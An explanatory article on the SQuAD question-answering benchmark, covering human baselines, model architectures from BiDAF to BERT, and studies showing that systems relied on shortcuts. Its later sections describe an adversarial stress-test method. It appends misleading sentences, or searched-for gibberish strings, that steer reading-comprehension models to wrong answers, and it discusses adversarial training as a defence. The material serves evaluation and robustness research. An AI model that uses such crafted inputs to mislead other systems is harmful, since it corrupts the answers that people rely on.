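Declerck and colleagues also object to the choice of people whose scores represent human performance. IBM's Deep Blue played chess against Garry Kasparov, and IBM's Watson faced two *Jeopardy!* champions, but language researchers have mostly compared their systems with whichever crowdworkers they could hire. Pay varied from $3.60 an hour for one SuperGLUE task to $23.75 for others, and for some tasks nobody reported it. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered the human scores, including SQuAD's.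 This is plausible, but they did not test it.

They also found that people and systems were often scored on different sets of questions. On most SuperGLUE tasks, systems answered the whole test set, while people answered a sample of 100 questions, which for one task was 3% of the set. SQuAD does not have this flaw, since Stanford's human score covers the whole test set. But that score still measures one arbitrary person against the others, as described above.

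Errors in the answer key are another, subtler problem. A question in MultiRC, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, asks what factors change the motion of a moving object. The key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. The two answers mean the same thing, so a careful reader is bound to lose a point. A system might still get both right if an accidental pattern in the training data matches the wrong label. If a key has enough errors like this, a system that understands less than people do can outscore them by following such patterns. It is hard to say how much this affects SQuAD, but Rajpurkar and colleagues considered 6.1% of a sample of 192 questions ambiguous, either because they disagreed with the crowdworkers' answer or because there was more than one answer.

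The broadest objection is to automatic scoring itself. Designing tests so that a program can mark them rules out many of the things that competent speakers do with language. Declerck and colleagues conclude that matching people on such tests is not the same as matching them in real use. This seems clearly right for SQuAD, where a high score is evidence of skill at span extraction and perhaps at closely related tasks.

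They also write that nobody can say people are still better than systems without a properly run comparison. For SQuAD, Miller and colleagues had already come close to running one. The best system led crowdworkers by 4.5 F1 points but led their trained readers by only 0.6, which is too small to mean much when the readers answered only about 1,000 questions. On this one task, with Wikipedia paragraphs, people and the best systems of 2021 were about level.

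### What the human score is good for

Rough human scores are still useful. Benchmark builders mostly want to know whether the questions have clear answers and whether systems have room to improve, and a rough score is enough for both. In 2016 the Stanford group's own model had an F1 of 51.0, far below the human score whether that was 81 or 95. The comparison becomes unreliable when systems get within a few points of people, because the uncertainty in the human score is then larger than the gap.

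Human scores are more reliable for comparing one test with another, provided the same people take both. The four English speakers who got an F1 of 80.7 on SQuAD got 69.4 on NewsQA, where they matched the reference answer exactly less than half the time. So NewsQA is either harder or vaguer, and systems should be expected to score lower on it too. But Trischler and colleagues' network was 19.3 points behind people on NewsQA and only 12.2 behind on SQuAD. Vague questions would lower both human and machine scores, so the wider gap is some evidence that NewsQA is harder for machines in particular.

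Miller and colleagues used their own scores in a similar way. When they wrote new questions about Wikipedia articles, XLNet's F1 and their own both fell by 2.7 points, so XLNet's drop doesn't suggest that its builders had tuned it to the old test. On questions about Amazon product reviews, the more than 100 systems they tested lost 17.4 points on average, while the people lost 3.0. Most of the systems' drop must therefore come from the systems themselves and not from harder questions. These cases would be hard to tell apart without human scores, and for this purpose it matters little whether the people were the best readers available.

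Declerck and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders train and pay participants properly, and report how many took part, what instructions they had and how their answers became a score. They also want builders to publish every individual answer, so that others can recalculate the human score differently. SQuAD partly does this. Its development set, with its reference answers, is public, but its test set is private, so outsiders cannot check the human score of 82.3 that systems had to beat.

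## How models learned to pick the answer span

A 100-word paragraph gives a SQuAD system 5,050 spans to choose from. In 2016 the Stanford group's program shortened that list and scored the remaining spans using hand-designed features. Neural networks soon replaced it by learning to predict where an answer starts and ends, without a list of candidates. From late 2017, the best systems also learned from large amounts of ordinary text before training on SQuAD.

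### Scoring phrases from a parse tree

Rajpurkar and colleagues began with software that draws a parse tree for each sentence, a diagram of how its words group into phrases. In "falls under gravity", for instance, "gravity" and "under gravity" are phrases, but "falls under" is not. The program could choose answers only from these phrases, which kept the list of candidates short but limited the score. In the development set, 77.3% of the correct answers were phrases in the tree, and the program could not give the others exactly.

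The model chose among the candidates using logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each feature of a candidate by a weight learned in training, adds up the results, and turns the totals into probabilities. Some features measured how many words the question shared with the candidate's sentence, with rare words counting for more. Others described the candidate's length or grammatical type. Most of the 180 million features were more specific, recording pairs of words or grammatical links between words. For "What causes precipitation to fall?", one feature records that "cause" is in the question and "under" is next to the candidate "gravity". If that combination often went with correct answers in training, it got a higher weight.

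The program gave the exact answer to 40.4% of the test questions and had an F1 of 51.0. A simpler program that counted matching words had an F1 of about 20. When the Stanford group removed the word pairs, F1 fell from 51.0 to 45.4 on the development set and from 91.7 to 53.5 on the training set. So the pairs helped with new questions, but they also let the program memorize the training questions, which is not surprising when it had more than 2,000 features for each one.

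The program picked a phrase from the right sentence 79.3% of the time, about twice as often as it gave the exact answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues concluded that most of the difficulty was in finding the exact span within the sentence. On the questions it missed, the program's average F1 was only about 18 out of 100, so many of its wrong answers must have shared no words with a reference answer. It did best on dates, with an F1 of 72.1, since a paragraph usually contains few of them, and worst on verb phrases, with 31.2.

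### Weighing each word against the question

Two months after SQuAD's release, Wang and Jiang (2016), in *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer*, replaced the hand-designed features with a neural network that learned the whole task from the training questions. They tried two versions. One picked the answer's words one at a time, and the other predicted only the first and last word. On Stanford's leaderboard, the version that predicted the first and last word scored 60.5 on exact match, compared with 54.5 for the other. Rajpurkar and colleagues gave its F1 as 70.3, more than 19 points above their own program. (The leaderboard has 70.7.)

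The best-known system of this generation is BiDAF, short for Bidirectional Attention Flow. Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016), in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, built it at the University of Washington and AI2, the institute that later released ARC. It works in five steps:

1. It turns every word of the question and the passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Words with similar uses have similar vectors. Most of this information comes from a ready-made set of word vectors, and the rest from the word's spelling, which helps with rare words.
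2. It adjusts each vector to fit the surrounding words, using a type of network called an LSTM that runs through the text in order and keeps a running summary. BiDAF has one for each direction. Before this step, the passage words closest to "When" are words like "after" and "before". After it, they include years such as 1945 and 1991.
3. It compares every passage word with every question word and gives each pair a similarity score.
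4. It turns the scores into attention weights, which determine how much each word counts. If a passage word has scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three question words, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. BiDAF uses these weights to average the question words' vectors, and attaches the result to the passage word.
5. It runs more LSTMs over the passage, which now carries information about the question, and gives every passage word a probability of being the start of the answer and another of being the end.

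For passage word *t* and question word *j*, with similarity score S(t, j), the weight in step 4 is:

weight(t, j) = exp(S(t, j)) ÷ the sum of exp(S(t, k)) over all question words *k*

BiDAF also uses attention in the other direction, which is why its name includes "bidirectional". It takes each passage word's highest score with any question word and gives more weight to the passage words where that score is high. The 2019 survey *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* lists BiDAF among the representative systems of this kind and notes that many later systems used attention in both directions.

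During training, the penalty for each question is −log(probability of the true start) − log(probability of the true end). The penalty is close to zero when the system gives both true positions a probability near 1.

### Choosing the start and the end

Suppose a passage contains the sentence "Work on the bridge began in May 1789 and ended in June 1793", and the question is "When did work on the bridge begin?" The probabilities below are invented.

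| | May | 1789 | June | 1793 | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of answer | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| End of answer | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The most probable start is "June" and the most probable end is "1789", but an answer can't end before it starts. BiDAF therefore considers only pairs in which the start position *i* comes before the end position *j* or is the same word (i ≤ j). Among these, it picks the pair with the largest product of start and end probabilities:

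- "May 1789": 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22
- "June 1793": 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.175
- "May 1789 and ended in June 1793": 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14

The answer is "May 1789", which is correct. The program can go through the passage once, keeping track of the most probable start so far, instead of multiplying out every pair.

The rule's weakness is that it treats the two ends of the answer separately. If the network gave "May" the highest start probability and "1793" the highest end probability, the answer would be the long stretch containing both dates, though nobody would answer the question that way.

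BiDAF scored 68.0 on exact match and 77.3 on F1. Seo and colleagues trained it 12 times and added up the 12 versions' confidence scores for each answer. This combination, called an ensemble, raised F1 to 81.1. Removing the attention from passage words to question words lowered F1 on the development set from 77.3 to 67.7, while removing attention in the other direction lowered it by only 3.6 points.

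In a sample of 50 wrong answers from BiDAF, half had the right words but imprecise boundaries, such as "1 to 7" where the reference was "articles 1 to 7". Another 28% came from complicated or ambiguous grammar. Asked what people later discovered written by Luther, BiDAF answered "A piece of paper" when the reference was "his last statement". Only one error involved a question that needed more than one sentence to answer. The sample is small, but the rarity of such questions fits with how quickly the crowdworkers had to write them.

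### Learning from unlabelled text first

BiDAF already made some use of outside text, since its word vectors were pretrained on it. Removing those vectors lowered its F1 by 10.5 points. But each word had the same vector wherever it appeared, so the month "May" and the verb "may" started with the same one. BiDAF had to learn how context changes a word's meaning from SQuAD's questions alone.

*Deep contextualized word representations* (2018) introduced ELMo, which gives each word a vector that depends on its context. The vectors come from the internal layers of a language model trained on unlabelled text, and they can be added to an existing system. On the SQuAD leaderboard, DocQA, an improved version of BiDAF, had an F1 of 81.0 in September 2017 and 85.8 with ELMo in November. The two entries seem to differ mainly in the added vectors, so this is good evidence that training on unlabelled text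 helped.

ELMo added vectors to a network built for SQuAD. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) instead trained one large network on plain text (pretraining) and then adjusted all of it for each task (fine-tuning). BERT is a Transformer, a type of network that uses attention to update each word's vector based on all the other words in the input. When the input is a question followed by a paragraph, the words of each can influence the other without a separate comparison step like BiDAF's.

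Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, roughly a thousand times as much text as SQuAD's paragraphs contain. They selected 15% of the words at random and trained the network to predict them from the words on both sides. Usually they replaced a selected word with a blank, but a tenth of the time they substituted a random word, and a tenth of the time they left it alone, because later tasks would have no blanks. The network also learned to judge whether one passage followed another. SQuAD's paragraphs come from Wikipedia too, so BERT had probably seen many of the test paragraphs, though not the questions about them.

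Fine-tuning on SQuAD added only two vectors, S for the start and E for the end. If T(i) is the network's final vector for word *i*, then:

probability that the answer starts at word i = exp(S · T(i)) ÷ the sum of exp(S · T(k)) over all words *k*

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. The formula for the end is the same, with E in place of S. BERT picks the pair with i ≤ j and the highest S · T(i) + E · T(j). This amounts to BiDAF's rule, because adding these scores ranks the pairs in the same order as multiplying the probabilities.

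In the larger version of BERT, the two vectors together contain 2,048 numbers, and the pretrained network has 340 million, compared with 2.6 million in BiDAF. Even so, fine-tuning BERT took about half an hour on one of Google's Cloud TPU processors, while training BiDAF took about 20 hours on a single graphics chip. A single BERT model had an F1 of 91.8 on the test set, and an ensemble of seven had 93.2. Both had extra training on trivia questions, which added at most 0.4 points.

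It is harder to say how much of BERT's gain came from pretraining, because BERT is also much larger than DocQA with ELMo and has a different design. Size alone raised BERT's F1 on the development set from 88.5 with 110 million parameters to 90.9 with 340 million.

The type of pretraining mattered more. Devlin and colleagues pretrained a version on the same text to predict each word only from the words before it, as most language models did. Its F1 was 77.8, about 10 points lower than that of a version pretrained on both sides of each word. In such a network, a word's vector contains nothing about the words after it, which makes it hard to find where an answer starts. Adding a new layer that used both directions raised F1 to 84.9, about 3 points below the version pretrained on both sides. So most of the loss came from not being able to use the words to the right, and a smaller part from not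 having been pretrained to use them.

### Passing the human score

The scores follow in order, with dates from the SQuAD leaderboard except for the logistic regression, which Rajpurkar and colleagues measured on the first version of the data.

| Date | System | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Logistic regression | 40.4 | 51.0 |
| August 2016 | Wang and Jiang's network | 60.47 | 70.70 |
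| November 2016 | BiDAF | 67.97 | 77.32 |
| November 2017 | DocQA with ELMo | 78.58 | 85.83 |
| 3 January 2018 | r-net+, Microsoft (ensemble) | 82.65 | 88.49 |
| 5 January 2018 | SLQA+, Alibaba (ensemble) | 82.44 | 88.61 |
| | **Crowdworkers** | **82.30** | **91.22** |
| 26 September 2018 | nlnet, Microsoft (ensemble) | 85.95 | 91.68 |
| 5 October 2018 | BERT, Google (ensemble) | 87.43 | 93.16 |
| May 2019 | XLNet, Google Brain and Carnegie Mellon | 89.90 | 95.08 |
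| April 2020 | LUKE, Studio Ousia and Japanese research institutes | 90.20 | 95.38 |
| July 2021 | ANNA, LG AI Research | 90.62 | 95.72 |

The human exact-match score was 82.304, calculated by scoring one crowdworker's answer against the others'. Microsoft's system scored 82.650 and Alibaba's 82.440. Of the 9,533 test questions, Microsoft's system got 33 more exactly right than the crowdworkers, and Alibaba's got 13 more. Both systems were ensembles. Microsoft's best single model scored 79.9 that month, and single models did not pass the human score until about May.

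The leaderboard lists Microsoft's entry two days before Alibaba's, but Alibaba announced that it was first. According to Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), a Bloomberg story, Alibaba said Microsoft's result became final a day after Alibaba's had. In a tweet on 11 January that GeekWire quoted, Rajpurkar also named Alibaba's system as the first to exceed human-level performance on exact match. He added that the next challenge was F1, where people still led by about 2.5 points.

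*Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, published on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, gave both exact-match scores and presented the result as machines beating people on one of the world's hardest reading tests. Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing, said in a statement that machines could now answer objective questions such as "what causes rain" with high accuracy. SQuAD has a very similar question, but it gives the system a paragraph that contains the answer. The CNN story, carried by WTKR as *Computers are getting better than humans at reading* (2018), also reported that Luo expected many workers to lose their jobs to machines.

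Some of the coverage also misdescribed the test. Bloomberg wrote that Alibaba's system had answered more than 100,000 questions, which is the size of the whole dataset, including the training questions. The Next Web was more sceptical about the claims, but it wrote that the systems could search all of Wikipedia, when they actually received one paragraph at a time.

According to Full Fact, one of SQuAD's creators told *The Verge* that "even elementary school reading comprehensions are harder". Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that computers were a long way from reading general text as people do. SBS's *Race on to make thinking machines smarter*, a version of an Associated Press story, describes a mistake by Microsoft's system. Asked which Carolina Panthers player had the most interceptions in 2015, the system chose Josh Norman, who had four, over Kurt Coleman, who had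 seven. The passage contained both numbers, and most people would have compared them.

The first system to pass the human F1 score of 91.221 was also a Microsoft ensemble, nlnet. It scored 91.202 on 9 September 2018, and a new version reached 91.677 on 26 September. BERT came nine days later. It is unclear how much nlnet relied on pretraining because, as Devlin and colleagues noted, the top entries had no up-to-date public descriptions. But BERT showed that a single pretrained network could pass the human F1 with almost nothing designed specifically for SQuAD.

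Later gains were smaller and came from changes to pretraining or to the Transformer. ANNA, for example, gives neighbouring words more weight in its attention (Jun et al., 2022). Two years after XLNet, it scored 0.6 F1 points higher.

By then, many teams had submitted systems to the same hidden test, some of them several times. Repeated testing can inflate the top scores, but it does not seem to have done so here. Miller and colleagues ran more than 100 systems on their new Wikipedia questions, and the systems' F1 scores differed from their old ones by only 1.5 points on average. A one-point lead on the old test corresponded to a lead of about 0.92 points on the new one, even among the best systems. The gains since 2016 were therefore almost entirely real improvements at answering questions like SQuAD's.

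## Tests of whether high scores required understanding

Systems got better at answering SQuAD's questions, but they could do that without understanding much of the text. Experimenters can check for understanding by removing something a reader would need, or adding something that should not bother a reader, and seeing whether the score drops. Several groups did this between 2017 and 2021 with systems built between 2016 and 2020, so their results don't describe today's language models.

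### Matching the answer type and the nearby words

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, discuss the question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage mentions building work on palaces and churches, and a later sentence lists examples with dates in brackets, including the church (1688–1692). A careful reader combines the two sentences to see that the dates refer to the building work. But because "when" calls for a date, a system could also get the right answer by picking the date closest to the church's name.

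They turned this into a rule that the answer should be of the type the question calls for and near words from the question. To see how far the rule could go, they built a small neural network that used little else. It scored every span of up to ten words by how well the span fitted the expected type and how many question words appeared close to it on either side. Its F1 on the development set was 56.2, about 5 points above the Stanford group's logistic regression.

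The second network, FastQA, also took word order into account. It ran an LSTM over the passage, as BiDAF does, but first attached two numbers to each passage word. The first was 1 if the word also occurred in the question and 0 otherwise. The second also counted similar words, and gave more weight to question words that were rare in the passage. Without these numbers, F1 was 58.2. The first number alone raised it to 71.8, and the two together raised it to 74.9. The finished version scored 77.1 on the test set, while BiDAF, which uses a far more complex method to compare the question with the passage, scored 77.3.

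Weissenborn and colleagues then checked 50 of FastQA's correct answers and 55 of its mistakes by hand. The rule would have produced 44 of the correct answers, and it accounted for 35 of the mistakes. The mistakes are better evidence because a correct answer that fits the rule may still come from understanding, while a system that understood the passage would have little reason to fail in the same way as the rule. One question asks which religion the Yuan discouraged in order to support Buddhism. The passage says that Buddhism, especially Tibetan Buddhism, flourished while Taoism endured persecution, and FastQA answered "Tibetan". The sample is small, and the group was judging its own system.

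Researchers now call a trick like this a shortcut, a way to get the right answer without using the skill the question was meant to test.

### First words and similar sentences

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) used BiDAF to measure the two parts of the rule separately. Their example is "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The passage, from the Wikipedia article on the film *Spectre*, says that hackers targeted Sony Pictures in November 2014 and released details of executives' confidential e-mails. Later sentences describe memos about the film and a statement by its producers.

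BiDAF answered "November 2014" even when it was given only the question's first word, "When", because the passage contains no other date. With another date in the passage, BiDAF could still have found the right sentence, because only one sentence looks related to the question. The question is supposed to require inferring that hackers who released a company's e-mails must have got into its e-mail system, but a system can find the answer without making that inference.

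To find out how common this was, the group gave BiDAF only the opening words of each question. They also counted how many of the question's words appeared in each sentence of the passage, leaving out very common words, and checked whether the answer was in the sentence with the most matches. They did the same with other tests, including NewsQA, whose question writers could not see the news article, and RACE, which comes from Chinese school exams. The SQuAD and NewsQA scores in the table are F1. The RACE scores are the percentage of questions that a different network answered correctly, and guessing would score 25%.

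| | SQuAD | NewsQA | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the whole question | 77.2 | 56.4 | 42.7 |
| Score with the first four words | 44.6 | 44.4 | 38.4 |
| Score with the first two words | 25.0 | 30.3 | 37.7 |
| Score with the first word | 14.9 | 23.8 | 36.4 |
| Answers in the most similar sentence | 76.3% | 46.3% | 23.2% |
| Questions that neither trick reached | 15.7% | 30.0% | 58.8% |
| Score on those questions | 45.2 | 40.9 | 23.5 |

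An average SQuAD question has about 12 words, and BiDAF kept more than half of its F1 when it saw only the first four. Four words usually reveal more than the type of answer, though. For example, "When did hackers get" also includes the word "hackers". Showing only the first two words, "When did", is closer to a test of answer type alone, and BiDAF's F1 was then 25.0.

In SQuAD, the sentence sharing the most words with the question contained the answer three times in four. Passages have about five sentences, so a sentence picked at random would contain it roughly one time in five. BiDAF's F1 was 80.6 when the answer was in the sentence with the most shared words and 66.4 when it was not.

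Sugawara and colleagues called a question hard if BiDAF scored an F1 of zero when given only the question's first two words, and the answer was outside the passage sentence most similar to the question. Only 15.7% of SQuAD questions were hard, and BiDAF's F1 on them was 45.2. Its F1 on the rest works out to about 83.

Part of that gap comes from how the group chose the hard questions. They removed every question the system had got right from two words, even by luck. On RACE this left a hard set on which the network scored 23.5%, worse than guessing. The group's hand labels also suggest that SQuAD's hard questions were more often ambiguous, and more often required outside knowledge, than the easy ones. Still, BiDAF's F1 of 45.2 is well above zero, so it must have learned something besides these two tricks.

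In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) trained BERT on five sets of questions and concluded that it, too, could do well on them without learning to comprehend what it read. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) reports that BERT could answer questions when most or all of their words were missing. The survey also describes a model that was given the passage "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." and asked who is not an actor. It chose Mark.

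### How much of the text a system needs

If most answers are in the sentence that resembles the question, a system may not need the rest of the passage. Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, counted the sentences a person would need to answer each of 50 questions from the SQuAD development set. One question could not be answered from its passage because it relied on knowing that Charles Dickens was an English Victorian author. Of the other 49, 45 (92%) needed one sentence, three needed two, and one needed three or more. The sample is small, but Miller and colleagues found a similar share when they labelled 192 questions, 8.9% of which required reasoning over several sentences.

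The group then trained DCN+, a strong system of the time, on only the sentence containing the answer. Its F1 was 85.1, compared with 83.1 when it had the whole passage, so the other sentences were not helping and may have lowered its score. Of 50 DCN+ answers still counted wrong under exact match, 29 were correct but worded differently from the reference answer.

In practice, the sentence containing the answer isn't marked, so Min and colleagues also tried to find it automatically. A standard search formula, which counts the words a sentence shares with the question and gives more weight to rare ones, picked the right sentence 81.2% of the time, compared with 91.2% for a trained network.

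Because SQuAD relied on questions that need only one sentence, it could not have tested much of a reader's ability to follow a passage from start to finish. These questions were not necessarily trivial, since a single sentence can be hard to understand.

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested systems with either the question or the passage removed. For the passage-only test, they paired each passage with a random question. For the question-only test, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered possible answers among them. A system that did nearly as well as before could not have been combining the question with the passage.

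| Test | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN news, missing names | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Children's books, missing names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's books, missing prepositions | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |

SQuAD held up better under these checks than the machine-made tests did. On the children's-book questions, a network filled in missing prepositions slightly better without the story than with it. On one of the 20 tasks in bAbI, whose questions a program generated from templates, the network got 91% right without the passage and 93% with it. Kaushik and Lipton judged SQuAD to be an unusually careful and challenging test.

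The low partial-input scores are compatible with the findings about first words and similar sentences because the experiments measured different things. A system that matches words between the question and the passage needs both, so it would fail as badly as a real reader when either is missing. The low scores therefore rule out the crudest shortcut, answering from the question or the passage alone, but they don't rule out word matching.

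### Adding a misleading sentence

To catch a system that only matches words, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. They made the sentence in four steps:

1. They changed the meaning of the question by swapping nouns and adjectives for opposites, and names and numbers for similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign television.
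2. They chose a false answer of the same general type as the true one, in this case "Central Park".
3. A set of about 50 rules turned the new question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and other crowdworkers threw out any sentence that was still ungrammatical or contradicted the true answer.

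Jia and Liang had up to five sentences to try for each question. In the main test, they put each one at the end of the passage and kept whichever made the system's answer worst. In a milder version, they added one at random.

In one passage, John Elway leads the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. An ensemble of BiDAF networks answered "John Elway". After the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." was added to the passage, the ensemble answered "Jeff Dean".

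Jia and Liang tested 16 published systems on 1,000 questions from the development set. They gave the same questions to crowdworkers and took the majority answer of three people. All scores are F1, and the average in the last column comes from Jia and Liang's scores for the individual systems.

| | Original passage | Worst of up to five sentences | One sentence at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 systems | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
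| BiDAF, single network | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 23.2 | 30.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

People's scores also fell, by 13.1 points in the main test, but the design exaggerates this drop. If five groups of people answer the same question, one group is likely to make an ordinary mistake, and the test keeps that answer. The random version is fairer, and there people lost 3.4 points while the systems lost 28.8. When a system went wrong, its answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

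The errors are consistent with word matching. Models were fooled less often on short questions, because changing one word removes much of a short question's resemblance to the added sentence, while a long question still shares many words with it. The BiDAF ensemble was also fooled less often when the question repeated a four-word phrase from the passage.

Jia and Liang lowered scores further by using ungrammatical text. They searched by trial and error for ten-word strings, including some words from the question, that would mislead a particular system. This cut the average F1 of four systems to 6.7. The strings were gibberish, and those that worked on one system usually worked much less well on the others, so the result shows how an attacker could break a system but not how well it would handle ordinary text.

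Jia and Liang checked 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures and found only one where the added sentence could pass for an answer, which suggests the test was fair in this respect. However, few real passages contain sentences made to resemble the question, so the fall in F1 is a poor guide to how often a system would go wrong in use. It is still good evidence of how the system found its answers.

### Questions about other kinds of text

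Miller and colleagues built new test sets from unaltered passages. They applied Stanford's procedure to a new set of Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, and matched the passage lengths to SQuAD's. The human scores in the table are the researchers' own.

| Source | Questions | Average fall in systems' F1 | Fall in people's F1 |
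|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The systems scored almost as well on the newspaper articles as on Wikipedia, but far worse on Reddit and Amazon. XLNet had tied with the researchers on SQuAD, but on the Amazon reviews it had an F1 of 81.7, while the researchers had 92.1.

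The better systems tended to lose less. BiDAF fell 21 points, from 77.2 on SQuAD to 56.2 on Amazon, while a large BERT model fell 11.9 points, from 92.7 to 80.8. Systems that scored higher on SQuAD also tended to score higher on unfamiliar text, but even the best trailed people by more on that text than their SQuAD scores would suggest.

The reason for the fall is unclear. The group used each system's SQuAD results to predict how far its score would drop because of differences in answer types, sentence structure or the reasoning required, and the predicted drops were far too small. Answer types explained two or three of the 14 points lost on Reddit. The reasoning required explained almost nothing, although the Amazon and Reddit questions called for world knowledge more often, for instance to connect two ways of saying the same thing. The systems may have relied on shortcuts that work best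 on encyclopedia prose, but the experiment cannot separate this from unfamiliarity with the way people write online.

Some systems had trained on five other question sets as well as SQuAD. The best of them did better on Reddit and Amazon than any system trained on SQuAD alone. Many of the rest gained little or nothing, and all of them stayed well behind people.

### Why training favors shortcuts

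A neural network starts with no preference for understanding over tricks. Training changes its numbers in whatever direction reduces the error fastest, and Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, set out to show that shortcuts usually come first. (This is not the group that collected the RACE exams.)

Researchers used SQuAD to make pairs of questions that differed only in whether a shortcut worked. In one set of 7,072 pairs, they reworded each question by machine-translating it from English to German, then to Chinese and back to English. The hard version kept the whole passage, which contained at least one other candidate answer of the right type. For the shortcut version, they deleted the sentences containing the other candidates. For example, the answer to "When did Luther graduate?" is 1506, the year he received his master's degree.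 The full passage also says that he entered university in 1501, so a system has to connect graduating with receiving a degree. Without that sentence, it can pick the only date.

A second set of 8,514 pairs tested word matching. In the hard version, the sentence with the answer was a paraphrase that shared few words with the question. The shortcut version also contained the original sentence.

BiDAF and BERT were trained on mixtures of the hard and shortcut versions of the questions, then tested on each version separately. In the first set, BiDAF's F1 on hard test questions fell from 69 when all the training questions were hard to 55 when 90% of them were shortcut questions. BERT scored higher overall but also got worse at hard questions as the share of shortcut questions grew.

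Shortcuts were also easier to learn. BERT took 250 steps to reach an F1 of 90 on its training questions when trained only on shortcut questions, and 350 when trained only on hard ones. When BERT could use only part of its final layer, 96 units were enough for an F1 of 91 on shortcut questions, while hard questions required 384.

Together, these two findings explain why a few hard questions do little to change what a network learns. In an invented example, a network that has learned the shortcut has an average penalty of 0.1 on shortcut questions and 2.0 on hard ones. If 90% of the training questions are shortcut questions, the overall penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.29, and learning to handle the hard ones can remove at most 0.2 of it. If only 10% are shortcut questions, the overall penalty is 1.81, and learning to handle the hard ones can remove at most 1.8, nine times as much.

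The training records of Lai, Zhang and colleagues fit this account. They trained BiDAF on two mixtures of questions, one with 90% shortcut questions and the other with 90% hard ones. Its scores on shortcut questions rose sharply within about 300 steps in both. Its score on hard questions then barely moved for the next 800 steps in the mostly shortcut mixture, but kept improving and passed 60 in the mostly hard one.

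Their questions are artificial, and automatic translation sometimes garbled them. When the group checked 80 by hand, four had no correct answer, and six of the 36 usable hard questions did not require the paraphrase. Even when 90% of its training questions allowed shortcuts, BiDAF answered many hard questions correctly, so training on easy material weakened the harder skill but did not prevent the model from learning it. SQuAD is probably closer to the mixture with many shortcuts, since Sugawara and colleagues' two tricks covered about 84% of its questions.

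Other regularities in the training data have a similar effect. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ko and others trained systems only on SQuAD questions whose answers were in the first sentence of the passage. The systems did much worse on the full development set, which suggests that they had learned to rely partly on the answer's position.

SQuAD's rules also encouraged guessing, since every question had an answer in the passage. In 2018 the Stanford group responded with SQuAD 2.0, which added questions that the passages do not answer.

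### Training systems to resist distractors

If systems learn tricks from their training questions, changing the training data might prevent it. Jia and Liang tested this by training BiDAF on SQuAD with a misleading sentence added for each training question. Its F1 in their main test rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and it lost only 0.7 points on ordinary questions.

Jia and Liang then moved the misleading sentence to the start of the passage and changed the false answers, using Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean, for example. The retrained BiDAF scored 39.2, not much better than the 34.3 scored by a BiDAF without the extra training. It seems to have learned to ignore the last sentence and reject a few familiar false answers.

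Training on more varied examples worked better. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, put misleading sentences in different places in the passage and made these examples a fifth of the training data. Their network improved on every version of the test, while one trained only with misleading sentences at the end still failed when the sentence was elsewhere. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reports that adversarial training also helped RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT, raising its F1 on Jia and Liang's questions by about 5 points.

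Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, diagnosed failures by training a model on a small number of examples from a difficult test and then testing it again. If the model recovers, its original training probably left a gap that a few examples can fill; otherwise the problem is deeper. On Jia and Liang's questions the model's score rose, but *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that its accuracy on the original questions fell, so it may partly have exchanged one habit for another.

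Systems also improved on the misleading questions without special training. Miller and colleagues ran their collection of SQuAD systems on Jia and Liang's questions and found that each extra point of F1 on ordinary SQuAD went with about 1.5 extra points on the misleading version. The results were more scattered than on the new Wikipedia questions, but the trend is clear. If the later systems had only become better at matching words, they should not have become so much harder to mislead.

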